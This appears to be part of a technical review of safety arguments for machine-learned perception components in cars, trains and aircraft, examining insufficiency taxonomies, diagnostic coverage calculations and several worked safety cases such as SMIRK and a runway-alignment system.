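*Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) sorts weaknesses into five categories: poor generalisation, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. It also separates inherited causes from acquired ones, by analogy with nature and nurture. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, better data or training can often fix an acquired weakness, but an inherited one is built into the architecture and is harder to remove. Engineers are therefore more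 likely to have to contain an inherited weakness.

Engineers at Bosch took a more detailed approach. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, listed nine "safety concerns" along with possible ways to address them. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, revised the list and expanded it to fourteen. They define a safety concern as a source of a functional insufficiency in a neural network, and group the concerns by where they arise:

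| Where the concern arises | Concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The open world | Limits on how fully anyone can specify the ODD; gaps in the data's coverage of it; change over time | Electric scooters appear on the roads, but the training data contain none |
| The data | Leakage between training and test data; poor labels; bias; mismatch between development data and real use | Nearly identical frames from one drive end up in both the training set and the test set |
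| The network | Side effects of training choices; unreliable estimates of uncertainty; brittleness; incomprehensibility | The network detects an object in one frame and loses it in the next |
| The evaluation | Mismatch between intention, specification and implementation; metrics that ignore safety; unknown behaviour in rare cases | A score gives a distant pedestrian the same weight as a near one |

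Abrecht and colleagues list sources of error instead of the errors themselves because the same error can need different remedies. Suppose a network misses a stop sign. If a pattern stuck on the sign confused the network, the source is brittleness, and adversarial training may help. If the sign has a new design that was absent from the training data, adversarial training is unlikely to help, but a monitor for unfamiliar inputs might. One remedy can also address several concerns. For example, combining the camera with other sensors makes the system less sensitive to confusing patterns and to detections that flicker from frame to frame.

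A safety case can treat some weaknesses more rigorously than others. In *On Safety Assurance Case for Deep Learning Based Image Classification*, Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg consider one cause of error in a traffic-sign classifier, the similarity between signs. They rate each possible confusion by how vulnerable the classifier is to it and how severe the result would be, and they demand more compelling evidence where the combined risk is higher. Mistaking a speed limit of 80 for one of 30 might be as common as the reverse, but the two errors would need different amounts of evidence because their severity differs.

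### The causal model

A list of concerns doesn't show how any of them leads to an accident. Burton supplies this link by adapting a model from research on dependable computing, in which a fault puts a system into an erroneous state and the erroneous state may lead to a failure. For a learned component, the chain has five links:

**cause → insufficiency → triggering condition → model error → system failure**

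Suppose the training set contains few people with umbrellas (cause), so the network hasn't learned to recognise them reliably (insufficiency). On a wet day, a woman with an umbrella steps into the road (triggering condition), and the network doesn't detect her (model error). If no other part of the system detects her in time, the car fails to brake (system failure).

Engineers can break this chain with design-time measures, such as collecting more images of people with umbrellas, which act on the cause or the insufficiency. They can also use operation-time measures, such as a comparison with the radar, to stop a model error from becoming a system failure. Burton also describes factors that make measures less effective. For example, images of a rare situation may be unobtainable, or engineers may be limited in what they can check in the network's outputs because the network is opaque.

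Engineers can run the analysis forwards or backwards. In the forward analysis, they take each kind of weakness and ask what causes it and what harm it could do. This resembles failure modes and effects analysis, an established method for examining the ways each part of a system can fail. In the backward analysis, they start with a failure found in testing and look for its causes. This can uncover weaknesses that nobody thought of in the forward analysis, but only if testing triggered them.

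In 2022, Burton urged that the coming standards on AI safety refer to a causal model. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), includes one that explains where the functional insufficiencies of an AI system come from. ISO derives safety requirements and risk-reduction measures from this model. The document extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI, and also covers systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance. Developers have to analyse the safety of their datasets as well as of the finished system, and re-evaluate the safety argument periodically while the system is in use.

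ISO/PAS 8800 gives principles for building a safety argument for each project, but doesn't specify what makes an AI system safe enough. ISO considers it impossible to set detailed requirements for an acceptably low risk, because applications vary so widely and the technology changes so fast. A manufacturer that follows the document therefore still has to justify every numerical target itself.

### Four kinds of evidence

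The first of Burton's four categories of evidence is the measured failure rate, as in a performance-level argument. Burton doubts that this evidence will usually be enough on its own, because tests can miss triggering conditions.

The second category consists of targeted tests of the network's properties, such as whether its errors are isolated or come in runs, how well it handles each relevant kind of input, and how much disturbance it tolerates before its answer changes. Engineers can also look inside the network, for example with heat maps showing which parts of an image influenced its output. Burton cautions that such methods may not measure anything that leads directly to errors, and sees them mainly as support for other evidence.

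The third category is operation-time measures, which include estimates of the network's uncertainty, checks for implausible outputs, comparisons with other sensors, and restrictions such as driving more slowly in bad weather. The fourth is design-time measures, such as a narrower ODD, a better choice of network or new criteria for the training data. A team also needs to show that its design-time measures worked. If it has balanced its training set, for example, it needs evidence from the first two categories that the detector has improved.

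Burton applies the scheme to the pedestrian detector. Two entries from that analysis show how a weakness determines the measures:

| | Missed pedestrians | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficiency | Poor generalisation | Poor generalisation |
| Cause | Incomplete specification, and too little human oversight of what the network learns | Conditions that differ from those in training |
| Design-time measure | Balanced training set | None |
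| Metric for that measure | Coverage of a model of the ODD | None |
| Operation-time measure | Comparison with other sensor data | Detection of inputs unlike the training data |
| Metric for that measure | Diagnostic coverage | Diagnostic coverage |

The false detections in the right-hand column have no design-time measure. This makes sense for changes that happen after training, because nobody can collect images of a vehicle that doesn't exist yet. For pedestrians that the network misclassifies, however, Burton lists only design-time measures.

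The measures also affect one another. Burton notes that filters may catch most false detections, but that there may be no effective measure during operation for some kinds of missed pedestrian. Engineers can then make the network report doubtful detections more readily, so that it misses fewer people, and use the filters to remove many of the extra false alarms. This can make the system safer even if the network's overall score is worse.

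Burton combines the evidence in one condition:

**(E₁ ≥ VT₁ and OT₁ ≥ DC₁) and … and (Eₙ ≥ VTₙ and OTₙ ≥ DCₙ) ⇒ 1 − λ ≥ AC**

Each pair of brackets covers one property or class of error. E is the measured value of the property and VT its validation target. OT is the share of the errors that the operation-time measures catch, and DC is the share they are required to catch. As before, λ is the failure rate and AC the acceptance criterion. The arrow stands for an inductive inference, not a logical proof. Burton says this inference involves a "leap of faith", which good evidence should make as small as possible.

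### How much a check catches

Diagnostic coverage is the share of a component's errors that the operation-time measures catch. As an invented example, suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians and a comparison with the radar catches 90% of those misses. Then

**remaining miss rate = 0.01 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.001**

which is one pedestrian in a thousand. The result is correct only if engineers measured the 90% on the misses that matter.

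Coverage would probably be overestimated if it were measured in a convenient way, by deleting some of the detector's correct detections from recorded drives and counting how often the radar reveals the gap. The detector had found all of these people, so most of them were probably in plain view, where radar also works well, while real misses include people half hidden behind parked cars. If the radar catches only half of the real misses, the remaining rate is 0.5%, five times as high as calculated.

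Even a correct overall figure can hide the most dangerous weakness. Suppose that real misses have two causes:

| Cause of the miss | Misses in 100,000 encounters | Share the radar catches | Remaining misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual clothing | 900 | 98% | 18 |
| Parked cars hide part of the body | 100 | 18% | 82 |
| Total | 1,000 | 90% | 100 |

Clothing causes nine in ten of the detector's misses but fewer than one in five of those that remain. Retraining the network to halve the misses due to clothing would cut its miss rate from 1% to 0.55%, but the remaining misses would only fall from 100 to 91. Halving the misses due to parked cars would cut the network's miss rate only to 0.95%, but the remaining misses would fall to 59, so engineers who looked only at the network's miss rate would choose the wrong improvement.

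Coverage also depends on where the car drives. In a district where parked cars cause twice as many misses, the same radar check catches only 83% of all misses, leaving 182. Burton therefore requires engineers to argue separately for each class of error that operation-time measures are effective.

The calculation doesn't necessarily save any testing. To show with 95% confidence that a check catches at least 90% of misses, engineers need to see it catch 29 independent misses out of 29. A detector that misses 1% of pedestrians produces 29 misses in about 2,900 encounters. Engineers could instead test the detector and the check together, without assuming anything about either, and would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure to support the same claim of one in a thousand. The calculation saves effort only if they can collect misses faster than they occur in ordinary driving, for example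 by staging scenes with parked cars. They then have to argue that the staged misses resemble the real ones.

### Evidence about internal logic

Error counts can't rule out that a network finds the right pedestrians for the wrong reasons. Feifel (2025), in *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, tried to produce direct evidence about a network's reasons. Detectors usually compute a long list of numbers for each small region of an image and predict boxes from these lists. In training, the numbers can come to represent anything that helps, so an engineer can't easily tell what they stand for.

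Feifel's network learns a reference list of numbers for each of four body parts: head, torso, arm and leg. For each region, it measures the distance between the region's numbers and each reference:

**distance = Σ (zₖ − xₖ)², summed over all the numbers in the list**

Here z is the list for the region and x is the reference for a body part. Training teaches the network to place regions that show a leg close to the leg reference and to keep background regions away from all four references. When the network labels part of an image as a leg, an engineer can see how close the match was. A simple rule also checks that each predicted box contains at least one body part.

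In an earlier version from the same dissertation, the network learned its own four references. It separated pedestrians from background, but the images closest to each reference had no obvious common feature, so people still couldn't say what the network had learned. Naming the body parts in advance solved this problem but requires body-part labels, which Feifel obtained mainly from computer-generated street scenes.

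The table compares the body-part network with one that also labels body parts but lacks the references. The counts of missed pedestrians follow from Feifel's percentages and include only clearly visible people within 24 metres, which Feifel takes as the braking distance from 30 km/h. A ghost detection is a false detection unconnected to any real pedestrian.

| Test | Without references | With references |
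|---|---|---|
| Missed, with one ghost detection per ten images | 47 of 2,083 | 43 of 2,083 |
| Missed, with one false detection of any kind per image | 36 of 2,083 | 40 of 2,083 |
| Silhouette coefficient, which measures how well clusters separate (at most 1) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Overlap with labelled body parts on real images, after training on artificial ones | 48% | 60% |
| Average miss rate on real images, after training on artificial ones | 11.7% | 10.0% |

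On artificial images, the two networks are about equally good at detecting pedestrians. Each is ahead by four people in one of the tests, which could easily be chance. Feifel therefore made the network easier to interpret without an obvious loss of performance. The gain in body-part labelling on real images is much larger, and suggests that the references helped the network learn features that don't depend on the style of the artificial scenes.

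The evidence that the body parts form clear clusters is less convincing than some of the scores suggest. The Davies–Bouldin index, a standard measure, hardly differs between the networks (1.60 against 1.61, where lower is better). Feifel also introduces a score, with a maximum of 1, that compares distances within a body part with distances to the background. The body-part network scores 0.85 with typical distances and 0.91 with near-worst ones. By definition, the harsher calculation can't give a higher score, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different calculation.

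Better internal logic didn't replace real training data either. When Feifel adapted the network with unlabelled photographs, its average miss rate on real images fell from 10.0% to 3.1%. The comparison network, trained on labelled real images, had a miss rate of 0.24%.

The dissertation also doesn't establish how far the boxes depend on the body parts. No part of the network assembles a pedestrian from a head, a torso and limbs, which Feifel names as future work. The network could therefore label legs correctly and still place its boxes partly based on other features. Checking that each box contains a body part can expose a false detection, but it can't find a person for whom the network predicts no box.

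In Feifel's safety argument, interpretability and generalisation are the only insufficiencies with supporting evidence. Its diagram marks robustness and uncertainty as open issues. Readers can therefore see which known weaknesses still lack evidence, but the diagram does not cover weaknesses that nobody has identified.

### Incomplete lists

No one can show that a list of insufficiencies is complete. This is a serious problem for the argument, because a detector may have a dangerous weakness even if engineers have dealt with every weakness on their list.

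The history of the lists supports this objection. Of the nine concerns in the Bosch list, Abrecht and colleagues kept six unchanged and expanded three into six. They also added two new ones after feedback from other engineers. The original list omitted one of these, the side effects of training choices, because it treated the training process as a black box. Six years after the first lists of neural-network weaknesses appeared, Pavlitska and colleagues still found no common classification.

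Some of the disagreement is only about how to classify the same weaknesses. Sämann and colleagues treat poor efficiency as a separate weakness, because a late answer is as dangerous as a wrong one, while Abrecht and colleagues include late answers among the properties to evaluate. A longer list of weaknesses therefore doesn't necessarily cover more dangers.

Safety analysis offers a partial answer, because errors are easier to list than their causes. A detector can miss a pedestrian, report one who isn't there, get their position or class wrong, or answer too late. Engineers can make a good case that this list covers every way a single output can be wrong, but they can't do the same for a list of causes, which would have to include all unusual clothing and all future vehicles.

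A complete list of errors helps with containment. Comparing the camera's output with radar can catch a missed pedestrian whatever the cause, even one nobody has thought of. But engineers can't measure how many misses from unknown causes the radar will catch, and some of those causes may affect both sensors, as heavy spray can. Abrecht and colleagues also doubt that addressing errors directly is enough, since the same error can have different sources that need different remedies.

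Engineers can also repeat the analysis to find more weaknesses. In Burton's cycle, they test the component, analyse its failures, improve it and test it again until the argument is sufficiently convincing. However, if they use the same test set in every round, they gradually adapt the component to it. Abrecht and colleagues warn that information leaks into development in this way even if the developers never see the test images, and that the measured performance can become unreliable. A team therefore needs new test data for its final claim.

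Engineers can also search deliberately for unknown triggering conditions and estimate how many they have yet to find. A statistical method from Alan Turing and I. J. Good uses the conditions that have appeared exactly once. Suppose that a detector fails under 40 different conditions in 100,000 representative encounters, and that 12 of these conditions caused only a single failure. The estimated probability that the next encounter brings a failure under a new condition is

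**12 / 100,000 = 0.00012**

Even if the engineers fixed all 40 known conditions, failures from the unknown ones would exceed an acceptance criterion of one failure in 10,000 encounters.

The estimate expresses the objection about completeness as a number that further testing can reduce. But it depends on how engineers group the failures. If they count umbrellas, ponchos and raincoats as a single condition called "rainwear", fewer conditions will have appeared only once and the estimate will be lower. It also applies only to the roads and seasons in which the encounters took place, so testing before release isn't enough. As Abrecht and colleagues point out, ISO 21448 requires developers to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable and to monitor vehicles in the field, where new risks can appear as the environment changes.

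### Missing thresholds

Even with a complete list of weaknesses, engineers would not know how far they have to reduce each one. Many of the available metrics have no known value that corresponds to "safe". One example is neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of test inputs activates. A team may raise it from 80% to 95%, but neither experience nor experiments show which level is sufficient for a pedestrian detector. Even test inputs that activate every neuron could omit people with umbrellas.

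The same problem affects the evidence about internal logic. Feifel uses a significance test to show that the average distance to a reference differs between body parts and background. With enough samples, such a test can detect even a tiny difference, but it doesn't show how well the two must be separated before a car can rely on the detector.

Burton acknowledges that safety engineers have described how to structure the arguments without defining in detail what evidence they need. Machine-learning researchers, meanwhile, have optimised individual metrics without showing whether this could eventually lead to acceptable safety. Burton's own condition includes a validation target and a required coverage for every class of error, but Burton gives no values for them.

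For some metrics, engineers can calculate the required value from the acceptance criterion. If no more than one pedestrian in a thousand may go unnoticed and the detector misses 1%, the radar check has to catch 90% of the misses. If the detector misses 2%, the check has to catch 95%. Miss rates and diagnostic coverage allow this calculation because they are calculated from counts of failures. To set a required value for neuron coverage or cluster scores, which are not, engineers would first have to find out how these metrics relate to failures.

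Burton calls for research of this kind. A team could train 50 detectors, measure each one's cluster score and count the pedestrians it misses on new data. If detectors with high scores consistently missed fewer people, the score would be useful evidence, at least for similar networks and roads. Feifel compares two networks, which is too few to establish such a relationship.

Until such results exist, choosing a threshold partly requires judgement. Pavlitska and colleagues show how engineers can at least decide where to be strictest. They consider what an attacker could do with each weakness and rate the risk as high for poor generalisation and poor robustness, medium for poor explainability and plausibility, and medium or low for poor efficiency. These ratings are also expert judgements, based on categories such as "rare input" and "needs physical proximity". Engineers can use them to justify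 putting more effort into robustness than into efficiency, but not to determine when that effort is enough.

Burton expects that for many applications a convincing argument will be possible only if developers demand less of the component. They could, for example, exclude heavy fog from a shuttle bus's ODD if they can neither make the detector reliable in fog nor find a check that catches its errors. The weakness would then no longer count against the safety case, provided the bus can recognise heavy fog and stop safely when it appears.

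## Evidence from worked safety cases

A worked safety case applies these styles of argument to one component. It can show whether engineers can build the argument and which of its steps are weak. Engineers write the case before the component has a service record, so it cannot show that the component was safe in use. The seven cases here differ widely in how much the component has to do and how much harm a mistake can cause.

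| Component | Stated context | Top claim | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre-noise classifier for chassis control | Cars on all kinds of road surface | The classifier meets its safety requirements, above all never to report a dry road when it isn't dry | Functional, with an analysis of weaknesses |
| Pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an emergency brake | Simulated country road on a clear day, with at most one pedestrian | The detector meets the requirements that follow from "brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent" | Functional, with a check to contain errors |
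| Stop-sign detector (BSI) | The ODD of a self-driving car | The detector meets three requirements for stop signs | Functional |
| Pedestrian detector (KI Absicherung) | Highly automated driving | Engineers have identified, measured and reduced the detector's insufficiencies | Insufficiency-based |
| Track detector (safe.trAIn) | Driverless regional train on open lines | A list of AI-specific concerns does not apply or is under control | Insufficiency-based, with a numerical target for the system |
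| Runway-position network | Simulated aircraft after touchdown | The network is safe as part of the aircraft | Functional, with an analysis of weaknesses |
| SimLingo, a complete driving model | Driving simulator | The system is sufficiently safe to use | Functional, for the whole vehicle |

### A classifier with a harmless answer

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*, by Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues, describes a classifier that determines from tyre noise whether the road is dry, meaning that nothing lies between tyre and surface. Microphones in the car's wheel housings record the noise, and other systems use the classifier's output to adjust, for example, the suspension or the spoiler.

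In an earlier version, limits in the vehicle's control software kept the consequences of a mistake small, so the road-condition classifier needed only ordinary quality management. The engineers, from the research institute Fraunhofer IKS and the carmaker Porsche, wanted to loosen those limits to get more benefit from the classifier. The classifier then received its own safety requirement, that it must not report a dry road when the road isn't dry. ISO 26262 grades such requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (lowest risk) to D (highest), and this one is ASIL B.

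Classifying a dry road as "not dry" is harmless, because the car only behaves more cautiously than it needs to. The engineers could therefore make "not dry" the answer in every doubtful case. The classifier gives that answer when predictions conflict, and reports a dry road only after combining samples from several microphones over several time steps.

The model is also simple enough to inspect. Training turns the sound into a list of features and produces a prototype, a typical example of a dry road. The classifier reports a dry road only if the current sample x lies within a distance r of the prototype p:

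**dry if ‖x − p‖ ≤ r**

For a fixed prototype, a small change in the features can't cause a large jump in this distance. If a sample from a wet road lies 0.3 outside the threshold, no change smaller than 0.3 can get it classified as "dry". Neural networks need a separate proof to establish a comparable bound. Burton and colleagues used the bound on distance to justify fewer road tests for factors such as tread depth. The prototypes also have the same form as the processed sound, so experts could judge whether they looked plausible. Neither property prevents an error when a wet road sounds like a dry one.

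The analysis also found that a single prototype works badly on completely new kinds of road surface. A learned formula that adapts the prototype to the current situation sometimes moved it slightly towards the sounds of roads that aren't dry, which makes the dangerous mistake more likely. The engineers proposed checking for uncertain and unfamiliar inputs during driving.

Even this small task involved too many combinations of tyre, road surface and other conditions to test. The engineers used expert judgement to reduce the number. For example, they tested only the smallest and largest tyres because they could find no interaction between tyre size and other properties. They then used field tests to look for anomalies that their list of conditions couldn't explain.

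Burton and colleagues consider the resulting argument convincing, and its reasons why the dangerous mistake should be rare are convincing. But they publish no failure rate, so the actual rate is unknown. They also do not settle what statistical performance they would need to show, when testing may stop or how detailed the list of conditions has to be. They recommend that a qualified outsider examine the argument.

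### SMIRK, an open emergency brake

An emergency brake has no safe default. If it fails to detect a pedestrian, the car may kill them, and if it brakes for nothing, the driver has no chance to counteract it. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for such a brake, together with its software and data, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They followed AMLAS, the six-stage York procedure, and believe they were the first outside its developers to apply it comprehensively. The brake exists only in a simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

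The developers kept the ODD as small as they could. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed. When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, then rejects the detection if that part of the image looks unlike the training data. Even for this ODD, AMLAS required 34 items of evidence.

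The researchers trained the detector on three simulated people and verified it on three others, a businesswoman, a boy and a male construction worker, along with cubes and pyramids. The results on the verification data were:

| Quantity | Limit | Detector alone | With the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of images | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m, as a share of images | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
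| False detections within 80 m, per 100 images | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The pedestrian detector exceeds the limit on false detections when used alone, partly because it mistakes pyramids for people. The anomaly detector rejects every cube and pyramid, but it also rejects real pedestrians, increasing the number missed within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927.

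Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 are images of one person, the construction worker. Going by the published counts, the system misses him in about 2,600 of roughly 29,000 images within 50 metres, or 9%, which is above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements, after separately checking children, whom they regard as the most troublesome group. The University of York had used highway construction workers as its example of a group that an average can hide, and this test data shows such a case. The additional misses come from a safety measure, a filter for false alarms, which makes a system safer only if it does not also remove real detections.

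The last row of the table concerns the share of five-image sequences with at most one miss. The minimum is 99% in the list of requirements but 97% in the test results. The component reached 97.7%, so it meets only the lower threshold.

The researchers then tested the whole braking system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with other objects. It never braked for the other objects. For every pedestrian, it began to brake at the first image after the radar's warning, but the car still hit two of them. It had slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before one collision. In the other, somebody ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and its speed fell only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second. Hard braking over even a few metres would have slowed the car more than that, so the warning probably came just before the impact. The detector still met its requirement, because the requirement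 applies only once the radar has given its warning.

The case contains no performance-level argument. The test scenarios form a regular grid of speeds, angles and distances and aren't weighted by how often each occurs, so the percentages aren't failure rates for any real road. The averages are also a poor measure of performance on partly hidden pedestrians, who appear in only 0.5% of the images with people. The complete component finds 78% of these pedestrians.

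Simulated data also made it harder to teach the detector what isn't a pedestrian. On a real road, a camera records thousands of things that aren't pedestrians, but in the simulator nothing appears unless a script puts it there. The detector learned to tell people from simple shapes only after the researchers added images of cylinders to its training data. Borg and colleagues say that how to specify such negative examples for simulated data is an open question. They also report that their industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names anywhere that might suggest liability.

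### From missed stop signs to a share of frames

Borg and colleagues took SMIRK's limit of 93% from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked it in their own tests. A manufacturer would have to derive its limits from the harm its vehicle could cause. Hawkins (2025) outlines such a derivation for the British standards body BSI in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. The example is the stop-sign detector that Paterson and colleagues also use, with the same requirements for detection, false alarms and position.

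The derivation starts with the acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, taken from a vehicle-level safety analysis. Dividing this by the number of signs a car encounters in that distance gives the acceptable probability of missing a given sign. Each sign appears in many frames, and a decision component determines when there is enough evidence of a sign. The share of frames in which the detector must detect the sign therefore depends on the frame rate, the decision rule and the car's stopping distance. In this example, it must detect the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres.

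Hawkins gives no figures for the first steps, so readers can follow the reasoning but can't check that 95% is right. The limit on false alarms relies heavily on the decision component. At 30 frames per second, a detector that reports a non-existent sign in 1% of frames does so 18 times a minute. A rule that waits for several detections will remove most of these if they are isolated, but not those caused by an advertising board that resembles a stop sign throughout the car's approach. Hawkins names such boards as a possible cause of false detections.

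This requirement is also worded wrongly. It states that, where there is no stop sign, the component shall not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame", which literally permits false alarms in 99% of frames. It must mean that more than 99% of such frames produce no false alarm, which is how Paterson and colleagues put it.

The argument covers only functional insufficiencies and assumes that other work deals with hardware faults. It is mainly functional, but ISO/PAS 8800 adds an insufficiency-based element by requiring developers to tell the team responsible for the surrounding system which weaknesses remain and for which inputs the component fails its requirements. That team can then add its own measures, such as a safe state for the vehicle when the camera image is too dark.

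### Two German projects that start from weaknesses

KI Absicherung ("safeguarding AI") was a German project on in-vehicle AI, with pedestrian detection as its example. *Assurance Methodology for In-vehicle AI* (Blank, Hüger and colleagues, 2022) describes a consortium of carmakers, suppliers, technology providers and research institutions, initiated by the German automotive industry association. The consortium wanted industry-wide consensus on a method of arguing safety, rather than approval of a particular detector. The method was meant to identify the insufficiencies of AI-based functions, make them measurable and reduce them.

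In one example from this line of work, researchers plotted the size of each pedestrian in an image against how well a network had outlined them. Larger people generally scored better, but some large ones scored badly, and several of these were riding bicycles. This suggested a possible weakness that the team could test with more images of cyclists. It also raised the question of whether the specification should count a person on a bicycle as a pedestrian. Such an analysis doesn't establish how much remaining risk society and the law would accept.

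*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) presents a large table from the safe.trAIn project, which worked on a driverless regional train. The project team starts with a published list of concerns and removes those that don't apply, such as problems with synthetic data if it uses none. It breaks each remaining concern down into goals and turns each goal into a verifiable requirement, which the evidence either meets or doesn't. Each row also names the stage of development at which the concern arises and a method for measuring or reducing it, so an engineer can filter the table for everything related to data collection, for example.

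Schnitzer and colleagues work through three concerns for a network that marks which pixels of a camera image show the track:

| Concern | Examples of verifiable requirements |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate labels | People inspect more than x% of the labels; annotators pass a test on the labelling rules |
| Synthetic data | The network performs about equally well on real and synthetic images, and its neurons respond to both in similar ways |
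| Lack of robustness | Performance stays above a threshold under each listed condition, such as rain, glare or dust on the lens |

One further requirement measures how much label errors matter. The engineers train the same network twice, once on accurate labels and once on labels with deliberate errors, and compare the two on an accurate test set:

**|PI(F_acc) − PI(F_inacc)| ≤ ε**

PI is a performance score, and F_acc and F_inacc are the two trained networks. The result applies to the network in the train only if the engineers train that network in the same way.

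Schnitzer and colleagues leave x, ε and all the other thresholds as symbols, for a team of safety, AI and railway experts to set. They dismiss deliberate attacks on the network with an argument instead of a test, because such attacks were judged very unlikely in the project's risk analysis. They don't claim that their example metrics are sufficient, and they note that dealing with every concern still gives no estimate of the probability of harm.

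The thresholds would be hard to set with the suggested score, intersection over union, which here compares the pixels the network marks as track with those labelled as track. On straight, level track, the share of the track's pixels that lies beyond a given distance falls with the square of that distance. If the nearest visible track is 10 metres away, only 1% of the pixels show track more than 100 metres ahead, and a network that missed all of it could still score 0.99. A train travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 1 m/s² needs almost 390 metres to stop, so the part of the track that matters most barely affects the score. Engineers could correct this by scoring each range of distances separately.

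The project considers a 1% probability of failure on demand an appropriate target, according to *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025). This means that the system may fail on one in a hundred of the occasions that call for it to act. Comparison with human drivers could lead to other targets. A simple assumption of one human error per thousand hours gives a comparatively demanding target, but recent studies found that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility, because they seldom see the obstacles in time to stop.

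A test could support a target of 1% with 95% confidence if it included about 300 independent demands and no failures. But obstacles on railway lines are rare, so most of those demands would have to come from staged or simulated scenes. The performance-level claim would then depend on the argument that synthetic images are a fair substitute for real ones, which is one of the concerns whose threshold is still a symbol rather than a number.

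The project bases its overall argument on suitable processes, unconventional forms of redundancy, an understanding of what causes the system's behaviour, tests with real and simulated data, and monitoring in operation. Thomas and Conrad doubt that measures inside a single learned component can achieve more than a low level of safety integrity. They expect most safety-critical uses to need architectural measures as well, such as a conventional program that checks the network's output or a comparison with maps.

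### Runway alignment and the overarching properties

Aviation has the strictest requirements of any of these cases. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) studies a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the centre line of the runway after touchdown. Engineers from GE companies did the work under sponsorship from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but it is not FAA policy. DAL A is the highest design assurance level, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Under US guidance, catastrophic failures should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, a limit a million times stricter than the one for Pai's taxiway alert.

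The argument uses three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to the detailed rules for conventional software. Intent means that the defined behaviour is what people want from the system. Correctness means that the system behaves as defined under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that anything in the system beyond what the definition requires does no unacceptable harm.

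The first two properties resemble the two halves of a functional argument, which are valid requirements and a component that meets them. Innocuity is harder to show for a neural network. In conventional software, engineers can look for code that no requirement calls for, but a network has no separable parts to check in this way. Thomas and Conrad note that a single random input can run most of a network's code, so the usual measures of test coverage are uninformative.

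In the proposed design, cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate network. Each network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing, and a flight management system combines the three results. Paul and colleagues took their data and models from earlier research with a flight simulator, in which the images show one runway from a camera on the right wing. Those researchers had shrunk each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels to keep the network small enough for Marabou, a tool for proving properties of neural networks.

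The network trained on all light conditions has an average squared error of 3.2 in the morning, 3.7 in the afternoon and 2.7 under cloud, but 15.7 at night. This measure combines errors in position and direction, so it can't be used to work out how many metres off the centre line the aircraft would be. Using three cameras can't fix the weakness at night, because darkness affects all of them at once. The data also come from only one of the three camera positions in the design.

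Test statistics alone can't show that the system meets its target. Even if the 26,396 test images were independent and the network had made no dangerous error on any of them, they would only support a claim that the failure rate is at most about 1 in 8,800 images. A top-level claim for such a system has to rest mostly on other evidence.

The hazard assessment traces loss of steering and wrong steering to two weaknesses of the network. It may react badly to slightly distorted images, and it may receive images unlike its training data. In road-vehicle terminology, both are functional insufficiencies. Paul and colleagues state their list of failure conditions isn't exhaustive.

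They chose the example to stress-test their arguments, not to get an aircraft approved. When they scored four candidate systems, they gave AI complexity and publication prospects a weight of 9 each, and the maturity of existing verification evidence a weight of 0. They call the results promising but say the approach needs more work to be robust and practical.

### SimLingo: one model for the whole task

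All the components so far have an output that engineers can compare with ground truth, such as a box around a pedestrian or a distance from a centre line. SimLingo has no such intermediate output. It belongs to a class of models that take in camera images and language, including passenger instructions, and directly produce driving actions and a commentary in words.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* outlines a safety case for SimLingo, a VLA-based driving system. The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use in the context of CARLA, a driving simulator in which other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. The researchers considered what a dangerous instruction could lead to in each of nine situations, such as overtaking, reversing and crossing an intersection. They also extended the usual hazard analysis with "safe events", the expected results of harmless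 instructions.

They derived two argument patterns from this, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones. Both are necessary, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. The paper's reason for the second is that the car should reach its destination without collecting too many penalty points, which has more to do with the simulator than with safety. On a real road, refusing an instruction can itself be dangerous, for example if a passenger tells the car to stop because they have seen a child that the car has missed.

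Whether an instruction is dangerous depends on the scene. "Reverse" is harmless in an empty car park but may be fatal with a person behind the car, so each test case has to pair an instruction with a scene, and someone has to label the pair. The published text gives no figures for how often SimLingo decides correctly. It leaves ambiguous and malicious instructions, conflicting perceptions and the handling of uncertainty to future work.

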